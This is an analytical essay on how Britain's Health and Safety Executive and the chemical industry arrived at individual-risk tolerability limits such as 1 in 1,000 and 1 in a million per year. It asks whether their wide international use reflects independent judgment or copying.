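# Shared origins of industrial risk-tolerability numbers and what their agreement is worth as evidence

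## Which risk numbers are said to agree, and why does their origin matter?

Risk-tolerability criteria are numerical limits on the danger that a factory, mine, pipeline or power station may impose on people. Engineers estimate how often an installation is likely to kill someone. If the estimate exceeds the limit, the operator has to add safeguards or, in the worst case, shut down. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety and major industrial hazards, published an influential set of limits in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992). Nearly the same figures now appear in safety guidance for ships, oil and chemical company standards, and some other countries' rules.

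Consultants often describe these figures as internationally accepted. That acceptance would be some reason to trust the figures if many societies had worked them out independently, but it would show little beyond Britain's influence if most users took them from Britain.

### What the limits measure

Individual risk is the chance per year that a hazard kills one specified person. It takes no account of who else dies. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, describe two accidents with the same individual risk, one that harms a single person and another that kills more than a hundred.

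Even this simple measure has more than one version. Spouge and Skjong (2015), in *Risk Acceptance Criteria and Risk Based Damage Stability*, a review for the European Maritime Safety Agency, distinguish the risk to an imaginary person who never leaves a spot from the risk to a real person who comes and goes. If the risk at a spot is 1 in 10,000 a year, someone who spends a quarter of the year there has a risk of 1 in 40,000. Two regulators who publish the same figure can therefore be setting limits that differ by a factor of four.

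Societal risk is the chance per year of accidents that kill many people at once. Regulators who limit it usually draw an F-N line, which caps the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, the 2001 document that extended the nuclear approach to all industries, gives only one point on such a line: an accident that kills 50 or more people should be no likelier than 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, was written for inspectors of major chemical sites. It extended the point into a line by assuming that ten times the deaths calls for one tenth of the frequency, so F times N is always 0.01. The limit is therefore 1 in 1,000 a year for accidents that kill 10 or more people and 1 in 50,000 a year for those that kill 500 or more.

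HSE divides risks into three regions. Above an upper boundary, called the limit of tolerability, HSE rejects a risk whatever its benefits, unless the circumstances are exceptional. Below a lower boundary, called the broadly acceptable level, regulators do not usually press for further reduction. Between the two, the operator may carry on if the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means the operator must keep reducing it until further reduction would cost grossly more than it gains.

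How much an operator must spend depends heavily on the word "grossly". In its chemical-site guidance, HSE valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million, a 2008 figure, and mentioned a suggestion that costs might have to reach ten times the benefit before an operator could refuse to pay. A plant close to the limit of tolerability might then have to spend up to £16.5 million on a measure likely to prevent one death, while one barely above the broadly acceptable level could stop at not much more than £1.65 million. HSE conceded that it was unclear how the multiplier should rise between those two levels.

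So a British limit is a backup to a demanding legal duty. A British government taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) called the country an outlier for using a test of gross disproportion. Where the law contains no such duty, the limit may provide most of the protection people get, and the same number is then a laxer rule. Spouge and Skjong think these legal differences partly explain why countries choose different values.

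### The common band

The figures at issue are all limits on individual risk. Together they make up what can be called the common band:

| | Workers | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of tolerability | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Broadly acceptable level | 1 in a million a year | 1 in a million a year |

Using HSE's data, Lewis (2007) writes in *Risk Criteria* that a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year is roughly that of making 116 hang-gliding flights in a year. HSE compared 1 in 10,000 with the average Briton's yearly chance of dying in a traffic accident around 1990, and 1 in a million with the yearly chance of being electrocuted at home.

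The upper limits are loose. HSE wrote in 2001 that they "rarely bite", and its accident figures for 1999/2000 support this, with 1 death for every 14,564 workers in mining and quarrying and 1 for every 21,438 in construction. The average construction worker's risk was thus less than a twentieth of the limit, though the most exposed workers in each industry would have been much closer to it. Lewis adds that oil and chemical companies often design new plants to between 1 and 3 in 10,000. Because almost every plant already meets the limit, a body could easily adopt it without thinking hard about whether it was right.

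HSE's position is that British employers must take any reasonably practicable safety measure, however small the risk. Below the lower figure, in the broadly acceptable region, the only change is that inspectors press less hard for further measures. Lewis describes this region less strictly, as one in which no further measures are needed.

### Who says that the numbers agree

The plainest claim comes from Lewis, a director of the consultancy Risktec, who wrote that the two upper limits "are generally accepted internationally" but did not say how many countries accept them. DNV's *Risk criteria* (2017), an article from the Norwegian classification society and consultancy, presents a set of individual-risk limits as commonly used. Stanley and colleagues, consultants who write about British chemical sites, note that industry has accepted the limits for many years, although they are not in law.

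HSE made a similar claim in 2001, writing that the upper limits "reflect agreements reached at international level", but it named no agreement there. Lewis, a consultant who reports acceptance abroad, credits HSE with the first use of 1 in 1,000 as a limit. The support looks circular but may not be, because HSE may have meant the International Commission on Radiological Protection, which recommends radiation dose limits and for which Spouge and Skjong list the same two values.

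Spouge and Skjong's review shows the extent of the agreement better than any of these remarks, because it compares the criteria industry by industry, from aviation to health care. Six entries in their comparison use one or both of the band's upper limits. Five are British, and the sixth is the radiological commission's. They add that existing maritime criteria use HSE's numbers. For the public near chemical plants, however, they list 1 in 100,000 in Hong Kong and Flanders and 1 in a million in the Netherlands, all three for a hypothetical person who never leaves the spot. Several industries have no individual limit at all. Spouge and Skjong concluded that some countries had adopted the British approach but that the overall pattern was one of "difference rather than commonality". "Generally accepted" therefore looks too strong, although their sample leans towards Europe and transport and so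 cannot establish what the rest of the world does.

The common band does not extend to societal risk, and nobody claims that it does. The line that HSE's inspectors used allows an accident killing ten or more people once in 1,000 years. The formulas that Spouge and Skjong list allow one every 10,000 years in Hong Kong and one every 100,000 years in the Netherlands. Lewis also found that regulators' lines differed by a factor of more than 100.

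### Four ways to arrive at the same number

A limit on tolerable risk is a judgment about what people should have to bear, and HSE accepted that one society may tolerate what another refuses. Suppose several countries with different laws, industries and accident histories each worked out a limit and all arrived at 1 in 10,000. The number would then be more likely to reflect something the countries had in common, such as what people will put up with from a neighbour's factory, than local habit. The agreement would be weaker evidence if the countries had not reached the number independently. Anyone who wants to apply the band to a new hazard, including advanced AI, therefore needs to know whether they did.

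The agreement would be worth most as evidence if the bodies had judged independently, each choosing its number without relying on another's choice. A body that did so should have left its own argument, its own accident data, and perhaps a record of the alternatives it rejected.

Copying would produce the same match without that work. It is a respectable practice, and consultants recommend it. DNV describes choosing from criteria already in use as a simple solution for an organisation that needs them, but adds that the values remain the organisation's own judgment. Spouge and Skjong argue that limits from other industries can readily apply to ships. Criteria that descend from one source by citation or copying form a lineage. Twenty criteria in one lineage represent a single judgment and nineteen decisions to trust it. Those decisions may add some evidence if the borrowers checked the number,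 but very little otherwise.

Two regulators might also set the same limit because they consulted similar accident statistics. According to Lewis, HSE chose 1 in 1,000 because it was close to the death rate of high-risk groups in mining, quarrying, demolition and deep-sea fishing. A regulator elsewhere could find a similar rate among its own miners and fishing crews and set the same limit without having read HSE's work. The match would mainly show that mining and fishing are about equally deadly in both places. It would not show that workers ought to go on bearing that rate, because both regulators would have assumed that existing practice is a fair guide.

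Regulators also have few numbers to choose from. Every figure in the band is a power of ten, and risk analysts round freely to reach one. HSE gave a woman's chance of dying as a result of having a child as of the order of 1 in 10,000, though a footnote put it nearer 1 in 13,000. There are only four powers of ten from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 inclusive, so two regulators picking among them at random would match a quarter of the time. The same number can also mean different things. According to the National Academies, the US Environmental Protection Agency treated 1 in 10,000 as a possibly acceptable cancer risk and aimed to bring most people below 1 in a million. Those are risks over a lifetime. Spread over seventy years, 1 in 10,000 comes to about 1 in 700,000 a year, which is far stricter than the British limit of 1 in 10,000 a year.

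More than one of these explanations can apply to the same number. If a regulator reads HSE's document, checks the figure against local accident records and rounds the answer to the nearest power of ten, three of the four are partly true.

When countries copy a risk limit, the number of countries using it adds no support by itself. The case for the limit is as strong as the original argument and any checks the borrowers made. Copying does not show that the limit is wrong, and if HSE reasoned well, a country that adopted its limits has good limits.

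A number's origin also affects how precisely it can be used. HSE tentatively proposed 1 in a million as a level of risk that does not change how people behave. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, which took over HSE's nuclear work, later combined that figure with a standard assumption that each sievert of radiation carries a 5% chance of fatal cancer. Dividing 1 in a million by 5% gives 0.02 millisieverts a year, which became the regulator's benchmark for people living outside a nuclear site. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, almost all from natural sources and medicine. The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* called the benchmark overly conservative. Its taskforce found that operators and regulators treat such benchmarks as real targets, although defenders say inspectors use this one only to decide when to stop asking operators to do more.

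The taskforce wanted ministers, not regulators, to define what is tolerable for nuclear power. *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*, by the law firm Reed Smith, says that the government told the UK Parliament in March 2026 that an independent panel would review how the nuclear sector interprets the framework, and that the panel was due to report by June. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) cites an analysis by the Centre for British Progress showing that the new risk definitions were more than 90 days late at the end of September. For other industries, HSE still publishes *Reducing risks, protecting people* as the account of how its inspectors evaluate risks.

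## How did Britain's safety regulator arrive at its numbers?

HSE published its limits because a planning inquiry asked for them. In the 1980s the Central Electricity Generating Board, which ran the power stations of England and Wales, wanted to build a new reactor at Sizewell in Suffolk. Sir Frank Layfield, a planning lawyer, heard the arguments at the Sizewell B inquiry over 340 days. Sirrs's doctoral thesis, *Health and Safety in the British Regulatory State, 1961–2001* (2016), describes it as the longest and most expensive inquiry that Britain had held up to then.

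Layfield objected that ALARP had no clear or widely understood meaning. Inspectors relied on the test of gross disproportion, but Hartford writes in *Tolerability of Risk and ALARP* that an explicit comparison of costs and benefits rarely played any part in the design and assessment of Sizewell B. According to Sirrs, Layfield also objected that experts at the generating board and the nuclear inspectorate decided what was tolerable, and the public had little say.

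In his 1986 report, Layfield therefore asked HSE to publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk from nuclear power stations, as a first step towards a debate among experts, the public and Parliament. HSE called this use of "tolerable" new. It defined tolerating a risk as living with it for the sake of a benefit while expecting somebody to keep watching and reducing it, whereas accepting a risk means taking it more or less as it is.

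HSE answered in February 1988 with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations*, and revised it in 1992 after public comments and a second inquiry, at Hinkley Point in Somerset. John Rimington, HSE's director general, led the work and, Hartford reports, wrote most of the 1988 text. The group that produced the 1992 edition included the director and a former director of the National Radiological Protection Board, Britain's advisory body on radiation. Both editions set the same limits, and the reasoning described here comes from the 1992 edition.

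### A ladder of familiar risks

HSE started from risks that people already run, and listed one for each power of ten:

| Chance of death per year | Example |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Five hours of solo rock climbing every weekend |
| 1 in 1,000 | Work in the high-risk groups of risky industries such as mining |
| 1 in 10,000 | Traffic accidents, for the general population |
| 1 in 100,000 | Accidents at work in the very safest parts of industry |
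| 1 in 1 million | Fire or explosion from gas at home |
| 1 in 10 million | Lightning |

These are all approximate averages. The first row gives an idea of how HSE arrived at such round numbers. An appendix puts the risk of rock climbing at 1 death in 25,000 hours, using British data from 1961. Climbing for five hours every weekend makes 260 hours a year, which gives an annual risk of about 1 in 96. The death rate comes from real data, but the five hours looks chosen to give a result near 1 in 100. HSE also noted that better equipment had made the 1961 rate obsolete for most climbers, which is why the example specifies solo climbing.

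### Workers: 1 in 1,000

HSE used radiation risk to work out its limit for workers. The National Radiological Protection Board had recommended that no worker should regularly receive more than 15 millisieverts a year. HSE used a 5% chance of fatal cancer per sievert, which gives this dose a risk of about 1 in 1,300. It compared the few workers near that dose with the higher-risk groups in risky industries, such as offshore oil workers, coalface miners and roofers.

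HSE then judged that a risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year was the most that any substantial group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Fishermen ran a higher risk, as did some small groups such as helicopter pilots, divers and demolition workers. HSE therefore thought it "reasonable to adopt" 1 in 1,000 as the dividing line for any large category of workers over a large part of their working lives. Lewis is slightly inaccurate in summarising HSE as having picked a number close to the death rates in demolition and deep-sea fishing, because HSE treated those workers as exceptions above the line.

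HSE admitted that gaps in the statistics made these groups' risks hard to estimate precisely. Its tables gave average death rates for whole industries, such as construction and coal, but the limit depends on the highest-risk groups within them. So 1 in 1,000 is an informed estimate, rounded to a power of ten.

Part of the step comes from HSE's convention of counting only deaths and counting them all equally. Yet by its own figures, a fatal cancer caused by radiation typically shortens the victim's life by about 15 years, and a fatal accident by about 35. A year's work at a risk of 1 in 1,000 therefore shortens life by an average of about 5 days if the danger is cancer and 13 days if it is an accident. HSE described a weighting that would correct for this but did not use it to set the limit. It noted that radiation workers also face some ordinary accidents, which partly offsets the bias.

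The judgment is in going from the risk workers accept to the risk a regulator should let them bear. A British man of 20 had about a 1 in 1,100 chance of dying within the year, so a job at the limit would have roughly doubled it. Some miners may have thought the pay was worth the danger and others may have had no better offer, but the death rate would be the same either way.

HSE based its limit on the large groups of workers at greatest risk, but it could have used the average worker in a dangerous industry. It put that worker's risk at roughly 1 in 4,000 in industries such as metal manufacturing and mineral extraction, so the same statistics could have supported a limit four times as strict.

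### The public: 1 in 10,000

HSE set the limit for the public by dividing the workers' limit by ten. It wrote that the highest tolerable risk to a member of the public from any single large plant "could not be less than ten times lower". Workers know about the risks they run and have some choice about them, whereas neighbours have no choice and some are especially susceptible to harm.

These are good reasons for a lower limit, but they would justify a factor of five or fifty as well as a factor of ten. The legal limits on radiation dose at the time also differed by a factor of ten, at 50 millisieverts a year for workers and 5 for the public. HSE had earlier given the same reasons for the lower public dose limit, and it may well have taken the ratio from there too, although it did not say so.

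The comparison with traffic deaths came afterwards, and HSE introduced it with the words "as it happens". The match makes the number easier to picture, and perhaps easier to defend, but HSE did not derive the limit from it. The comparison is also awkward, because nearly everybody at risk from traffic also benefits from the roads. HSE observed that people want risks imposed by others to be very low compared with those they choose to take.

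The public limit is therefore not based on separate data. If HSE had set the limit for workers at 1 in 4,000, the same division by ten would have given 1 in 40,000 for the public. A country that uses both of HSE's upper limits agrees with Britain on one estimate and one ratio, which is weaker evidence than agreement on two separately derived numbers.

HSE reconsidered the public limit in 1992 because Michael Barnes, who had conducted the Hinkley Point inquiry, wanted a stricter one. It kept 1 in 10,000 for industry in general and adopted 1 in 100,000 as a benchmark for new nuclear stations.

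### Broadly acceptable: 1 in a million

For the lower boundary, HSE asked at what level it would be unreasonable to seek further improvements that cost money. It suggested that this "might be taken to be" 1 in a million a year, because such a risk adds so little to the ordinary risks of life. For a man of 20, it raises the chance of dying that year by about a tenth of 1%. For a man of 60, whose chance was already 1 in 65, the increase is less than a hundredth of 1%.

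HSE then claimed that a risk of this size, about that of being electrocuted at home, does not worry people or change their ordinary behaviour. It supported this psychological claim with death rates and cited no study of how people behave. HSE also set two conditions, that there is a benefit and that people take proper precautions. Both hold for household electricity, but the first may not hold for someone who lives beside a chemical works and gets nothing from it. HSE's own observation about imposed risks also counts against the comparison in that case.

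In 2001, HSE gave two further arguments for the figure. One was that people face a background risk of death of about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime, and 1 in a million is extremely small by comparison. The other was that electricity kills a few people each year but saves many more by providing light and heat and running life-support machines. The second argument is a good defence of electricity, but it does little to justify a hazard that carries the same risk and saves nobody.

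HSE also stated in 2001 that the lower figure applied to both workers and the public, although the upper figures for the two groups differ by a factor of ten. It did not explain why it separated the groups only at the upper level. Presumably it thought a risk of 1 in a million was too small for the distinction to matter.

### What came before 1988

A study group on risk assessment set up by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, reported in 1983. Hartford, whose paper draws heavily on Rimington's advice, writes that this report "significantly influenced" HSE's 1988 conclusions about how much risk the public might tolerate. HSE acknowledged a smaller influence in its 1992 appendix, which took its figures for medical and sporting risks, including rock climbing, from the Royal Society's report.

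HSE's numbers also developed through its advice on town planning. HSE advises local authorities on whether to allow new buildings near sites such as chlorine stores and petrochemical works, and in 1989 it published risk criteria for this advice. It later named three influences on the criteria: the 1988 nuclear document, ten years of its own work on major hazards, and the thinking of the Advisory Committee on Major Hazards. This committee advised the Health and Safety Commission, the body above HSE, and had quoted the Royal Society's study group. HSE cites the committee's third report, published in 1984.

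The Royal Society's ideas could therefore have reached the planning criteria through both the committee and the nuclear document. The nuclear and planning criteria both contain the figure of 1 in a million, but treating this as independent agreement between nuclear and chemical specialists would probably count some of the same influence twice. It is hard to say how much, because HSE described "concepts" and "thinking" being passed on but did not trace any particular number.

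The planners made two changes. They set their upper figure at 1 in 100,000, ten times stricter than the nuclear document's limit for the public, and HSE explained that it costs relatively little to stop a development before building starts. They also measured the yearly chance of receiving a "dangerous dose" of heat, blast or toxic gas, rather than the chance of death. Such a dose would severely distress or injure most people and might kill the susceptible, so the chance of death is lower than their figures.

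*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* explained that HSE's planning criteria were based on the chance of receiving a dangerous dose, but its next paragraph called the same figures risks of death. If HSE can confuse the two when describing its own criteria, an organisation abroad that copies the numbers could easily do the same.

Radiological advice is another possible source of the numbers, though the evidence is suggestive rather than clear. By 1992 the International Commission on Radiological Protection had raised its estimate of the harm from radiation and recommended limiting workers to an average of 20 millisieverts a year. British guidance followed. Under the risk factor HSE used, 20 millisieverts corresponds to a risk of exactly 1 in 1,000. The old legal limit of 50 would have meant a risk of 1 in 400, well above what HSE considered tolerable.

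The match cannot explain the workers' limit, though, because HSE had published that limit in 1988, before the change. The public limit doesn't match. A risk of 1 in 10,000 corresponds to 2 millisieverts a year, when the legal limit was 5 and government departments worked to a long-term average of 1. If HSE had these radiation limits in mind when it wrote of "agreements reached at international level", its figures fit them better for workers than for the public.

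Neither HSE nor Rimington explains how the Royal Society's group arrived at its view. The British numbers therefore go back at least to 1983, and HSE's choice was not a wholly independent judgment. But HSE also gave its own argument, about miners, roofers and traffic, which anyone borrowing its numbers could have tested against local statistics.

### From nuclear power to all work

The government created HSE in 1975 by merging several inspectorates that worked to different legal standards. Factory inspectors asked what was "reasonably practicable", while air-pollution inspectors asked for the "best practicable means". Sirrs argues that the tolerability framework gave them a common language. By the late 1990s HSE also had reason to explain itself to the public. Governments had for years played down the danger to people from BSE, a brain disease of cattle. Ministers admitted in 1996 that it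 might be linked to human deaths, which damaged trust in regulators generally. HSE issued *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* as a discussion document in May 1999 and in final form in 2001.

In its 2001 document, HSE meant the three regions to apply to every hazard at work. The numerical limits covered only deaths, and HSE described them as guidelines to be interpreted with common sense, although the document is often taken as the source of general limits for industry. HSE's exposure limits for harmful chemicals, for example, fit into the same three regions but do not correspond to 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. For most chemicals, HSE lacked the data to turn an exposure into a probability of harm.

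HSE was especially cautious about the upper boundary, where it wrote that it had no criterion as widely applicable as 1 in a million. It repeated the two upper limits from the nuclear document, adding that they came from the activities that were hardest to control. It offered no new derivation, and in one sense it needed none, since it had already proposed the limits in 1992 for workers "in any industry" and for the public near any large industrial hazard. But HSE had justified 1 in 1,000 by arguing that large groups of workers ordinarily accepted that risk, which was a fact about Britain around 1990 that might have changed. Its own accident figures for 1999/2000 were far below the limit, yet it kept the limit without making a new estimate for the most exposed groups, so the number appears to have been carried over rather than based on current evidence.

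HSE's own examples show how little it relied on the numbers when deciding whether to act. In the late 1990s, the public's average risk of death from gas, through fire, explosion or carbon monoxide, was about 1 in 1.5 million a year, which is inside the broadly acceptable region. HSE still took firm enforcement action, because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and endangering their tenants, many of them young.

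Adventure holidays are a similar case. Four young people died in a canoeing accident in Lyme Bay in 1993, and the government introduced a licensing scheme for activity centres in 1996. The public wanted the scheme even though the Health and Safety Commission had pointed out that the historic risk of death was low and that licensing was normally for things like explosives and nuclear plants.

Many employers and safety specialists told HSE that they would like to follow its approach. HSE welcomed this, provided that their own decisions took into account the different context in which a regulator uses the framework. HSE considers a much broader range of consequences than it expects an employer to consider. It also hoped to encourage consistency among regulators whose work overlapped with its own, but it wrote that consistency "does not mean uniformity". It wanted each regulator to apply the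 same philosophy in a way that suited its circumstances.

HSE addressed these remarks to a British audience, not to foreign governments, but they still make it difficult to read the document as an offer of ready-made limits. Holmes, an HSE official, reports in *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*, a personal account, that the philosophy of the nuclear document won considerable acceptance among other regulators and industries.

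### Rimington's account and its warning

Rimington wrote a short description of the approach in December 2014. It is the best evidence of what he, as the main author, intended, though he wrote it 26 years after the event. Sirrs regards another of Rimington's recollections, about how HSE's inspectors thought in the 1970s, as partly a rationalisation in hindsight. Hartford, an engineer at the Canadian electricity company BC Hydro, based a 2021 conference paper on the description and on years of correspondence with Rimington.

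Rimington's account of the numbers agrees with the 1992 text. The group began by asking what levels of risk the public actually accepts, from hazardous plants and from nature. It decided that any numerical limit should be "roughly derived" from those levels and that risk calculations needed a considerable margin for error. Hartford adds that the group counted risks that people accept "even if unknowingly". People can't agree to a risk they don't know about, so the method partly measures what they have been exposed to rather than what they would consent to.

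Rimington also recalled an allowance for people's particular aversion to nuclear risks. That allowance is hard to find in the individual limits, because HSE proposed the same ones for nuclear and other plants.

In Rimington's description, a British regulator negotiates a safe arrangement with the operator and can use compulsory powers if the talks fail, while German regulators rely on fixed standards and treat a plant that meets them as safe. The British method, including its numbers, depends on a powerful and well-informed regulator who will challenge the operator, and on a society that accepts that some risk will always remain. Hartford concludes that the framework is "not necessarily directly transferable" to other regulatory systems.

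Rimington describes how British officials negotiating exposure limits for chemicals typically preferred a higher number, to allow for commercial realities, and relied on strict regulation to push actual exposures below it. If HSE thought about its limits on risk in the same way, then it set 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 deliberately loose, and considered them tolerable only because inspectors would keep pressing for lower risks.

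Even within Britain, Rimington thought, the approach suited some hazards better than others. It assumes a "malleable" plant, one whose operator can keep improving it at reasonable cost as parts wear out and technology advances. Most industrial plants are malleable, but a dam is not, because strengthening it after construction is usually very expensive. Rimington still thought it sensible to set a numerical goal for a dam and design to it. Hartford infers that designers should aim from the start for roughly the broadly acceptable level, since there will be few affordable chances to reduce the risk later. On that reading, a dam that only just meets HSE's upper limit falls short of the framework's intended standard.

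## What did chemical engineers and risk consultants add, and how did they spread the numbers?

By 1988, when HSE published its limits, engineers at Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), a large British chemical company, had used numerical targets for deaths at work for about fifteen years. ICI's plants had grown larger during the 1960s and ran at higher temperatures and pressures. After one or two dangerous incidents, the engineers decided that learning from past accidents was no longer enough. They described their methods at symposia of the Institution of Chemical Engineers, a professional body based in Britain, which published the papers. Anyone in the industry could therefore see how ICI had chosen its numbers.

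### A target based on ICI's own record

ICI measured danger by the fatal accident rate, which is the number of deaths per 100 million hours of exposure to a hazard. A thousand people who each work 2,500 hours a year for 40 years work 100 million hours in total, so the rate is also the number of them who would die at work during their careers. Multiplying the rate by the hours a person works in a year and dividing by 100 million gives the yearly individual risk.

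Bulloch, in *The Development and Application of Quantitative Risk Criteria for Chemical Processes*, a paper from about 1973, listed rates for various occupations, using figures that Sowby had compiled in 1964. These are some of them, converted at 2,500 hours a year:

| Occupation | Fatal accident rate | Yearly individual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical industry | 3.5 | 1 in 11,400 |
| British industry as a whole | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
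| Steel industry | 8 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Fishing | 35 | 1 in 1,140 |
| Coal mining | 40 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Railway shunting | 45 | 1 in 890 |

The chemical industry was already near the safe end of the range, and ICI wanted its new plants to match the best it had achieved. No employee on a new plant was to run a greater risk than the company's average over its ten safest consecutive years. Roughly half of ICI's deaths came from falls, road accidents and similar mishaps, which plant designers could do little to prevent. ICI therefore required designers to keep the risk from explosions, gas releases and other process hazards to no more than half the average rate for those ten years.

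A few years later, Gibson's *The Quantitative Measurement of Process Safety* set the target at 2 for all process hazards together, or 1 in 20,000 a year for someone who works 2,500 hours. If designers could not be sure they had found every hazard, each one had to stay below 0.4, or 1 in 100,000 a year. Trevor Kletz, another ICI engineer, had suggested roughly that figure because it was a tenth of the industry's overall rate of 3.5.

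Gibson admitted that ICI had reached the figure of 2 "subjectively". By starting from its own record, ICI assumed that the record was good enough to build on, and its evidence for that was mostly a comparison with more dangerous jobs. Gibson also wrote that cost had not influenced the choice. But Bulloch reported that designers could usually meet the target with changes that barely affected a project's cost, so ICI seldom had to decide how much it would pay to meet it.

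Bulloch worked through an imaginary plant where too much chlorine in a gas mixture could cause a detonation. Combining the failure rates of the valves, the pipes and the automatic shutdown system gave 0.071 detonations a year, or one every 14 years. Each of the four shift operators would be on duty for a quarter of the detonations, would spend a sixth of the shift close to the reactor, and would have a 1 in 20 chance of dying if caught in the blast. Multiplied together, these figures give each operator a risk of about 1 in 6,800 a year, or a fatal accident rate of 6.8 for someone who works 2,200 hours a year. That was too high, but spending £2,000 on a better shutdown system brought the rate down to 0.45.

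The method makes its assumptions visible, and some of them are uncertain. The 1 in 20 chance of dying was only the best estimate available. If it had been 1 in 5, the improved plant would have had a rate of 1.8, and this one hazard would have used up nearly the whole allowance.

Where a plant could not meet the target, ICI used a second test, the cost per life saved. Bulloch calculated that the £2,000 was equivalent to about £500 a year, so ICI was paying about £900,000 for each life saved. When ICI applied the same calculation to its past decisions, the results ranged from tens of thousands of pounds per life to hundreds of millions, which showed that it had been spending its safety money inconsistently. Gibson suggested a standard figure of between £100,000 and £1 million per life, at a time when road planners were using £39,300.

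ICI made less progress on a target for the public. Few members of the public died in chemical accidents, so there was no record to derive a target from. Bulloch compared the problem with other risks that people do not choose, such as lightning, which killed about 1 in 10 million people a year in Britain, and appealed to other responsible bodies to join the debate. Gibson thought that a rate between 0.001 and 0.02 should cause little public concern, then asked the audience how to choose a figure. For somebody exposed all year, that range runs from about 1 in 11 million a year to 1 in 570,000, which includes 1 in a million but also many other possible targets.

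### How much HSE owed to the chemical industry

Gibson explained how much ICI should be prepared to spend to save a life, and said that "our standard may well have a strong influence on statutory legislation".

ICI's target, however, falls between HSE's two boundaries. At 1 in 20,000 a year, it was twenty times stricter than HSE's limit for workers, and it is still ten times stricter if doubled to allow for falls and road accidents. The two numbers were also used differently. A designer at ICI could stop reducing a risk once it was down to the target. Above the target, the company weighed costs against benefits, and Gibson was explicit that a higher risk was not necessarily unacceptable. The nearest equivalent in HSE's scheme is the broadly acceptable level of 1 in a million, which is fifty times stricter than ICI's target.

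Coal mining's rate of 40 converts to exactly 1 in 1,000 a year, but the match with HSE's limit is probably a coincidence. HSE based its limit on the riskiest large groups of workers around 1990, whereas Sowby's figure was an average for a whole industry a generation earlier. HSE's 1992 references also do not include the ICI papers, although official documents often omit sources their writers have read.

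Gibson argued that the public deserved a lower limit because employees have training and protective clothing and choose to work in the industry, while neighbours have the risk imposed on them. HSE later gave much the same argument for making the public's limit ten times stricter, but Gibson's range for the public was about 30 to 570 times stricter than the target for employees. The American engineer Chauncey Starr had concluded in 1969 that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times higher than involuntary ones. The same argument had thus led to ratios from 10 to about 1,000, so HSE's factor of ten needs some other justification.

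The Advisory Committee on Major Hazards is more likely to have been an influence, since HSE drew on its third report for its planning criteria. *Criteria for Use in the Assessment and Control of Major Hazards*, a mid-1980s paper by Helsby and White, quotes the committee's first report, from 1976. That report suggested that a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a serious accident at a chemical plant might be just on the borderline of acceptability. It came out seven years before the Royal Society's report and twelve years before HSE set the same number as its limit for the public.

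The number may well have passed from the committee to HSE, but if so, its meaning changed. The committee's figure was for an accident that caused death or injury at a plant, whereas HSE's is for the death of one specified person, who might be away when the accident happened or might survive it. Helsby and White complained that the committee had not made clear whether it meant the risk to plant operators or to other people, and decided that it ought to mean operators.

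Helsby and White, who were consultants, started their own derivation from ICI's figure. They took a fatal accident rate of 2 to be implicitly acceptable to operators and trade unions, since it was about half the industry's existing rate. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, it comes to 1.75 in 10,000, which they noted was in line with the committee's number. To work out a neighbour's risk from a hazard of that frequency, they assumed that the wind was equally likely to carry a gas cloud into any of twelve sectors around the plant, and that someone in its path had a 1 in 10 chance of dying. The neighbour's risk came to about 1.5 in a million a year.

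They judged this acceptable because it was close to 1 in a million. But, as they said, they had chosen the wind pattern and the chance of dying for illustration. If the chance of dying had been 1 in 2, the answer would have been about 7 in a million. The calculation shows how a company could check its plants against 1 in a million, but it gives hardly any reason to think that number is right.

For that, Helsby and White relied on a "general consensus" that people ignore a risk of 1 in a million a year when they make decisions. They cited four publications from 1976 to 1978: one each from the National Radiological Protection Board, the International Commission on Radiological Protection and a Royal Commission that had studied nuclear power, and a book on the environment by Lord Ashby. HSE later made almost the same claim, that such a risk does not change people's behaviour, and its working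 group included two of the Board's leaders. When chemical consultants and nuclear regulators agreed on 1 in a million, they were probably both repeating what radiation specialists had been saying for a decade.

The chemical industry had a direct way to influence HSE's thinking by 1992. The working group that produced the revised document included Brian Street, the non-executive chairman of the industrial gas company Air Products, and David Slater, the government's chief inspector of pollution. HSE also listed two internal reports by the oil company BP as further reading, one on how BP developed its own criteria for acceptable risk.

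The BP reports date from 1990, so they cannot be the source of limits that HSE published in 1988 and left unchanged in 1992. BP might have taken ideas from HSE, or each might already have known the other's work. The reading list and the acknowledgements show that the regulator and the industry were in close contact by then. A company limit from the 1990s that matches HSE's therefore cannot count as an independent opinion unless the company recorded its own reasoning.

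### Firms that carried the method abroad

In 1992 HSE wrote that its approach had attracted attention around the world. By then consultants had been selling risk assessment abroad for a decade, and British law gave them plenty of work at home. Helsby and White observed that the new rules on major accident hazards implied a calculation of risk, which would be meaningless without a criterion to compare it with. They were not sure that HSE would supply one, so they offered companies a way to derive their own.

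The same gap appeared offshore after a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in the North Sea in 1988. Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended that operators set their own risk criteria, subject to HSE's scrutiny. HSE was to propose only one number at first, for the refuge where a platform's crew would shelter from a fire. It suggested that the chance of a breach should be below 1 in 1,000 a year. This matches the limit for workers, but it applies to a shelter, and HSE pointed out that a breach would not necessarily kill anyone.

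According to *Prof David Slater*, a biography from Cambridge University's Bennett School, Slater taught chemical engineering at Imperial College and then founded the consultancy Technica, which applied risk assessment to offshore and petrochemical plants in the 1970s and 1980s. He later became chief inspector of pollution, and in that post joined HSE's working group.

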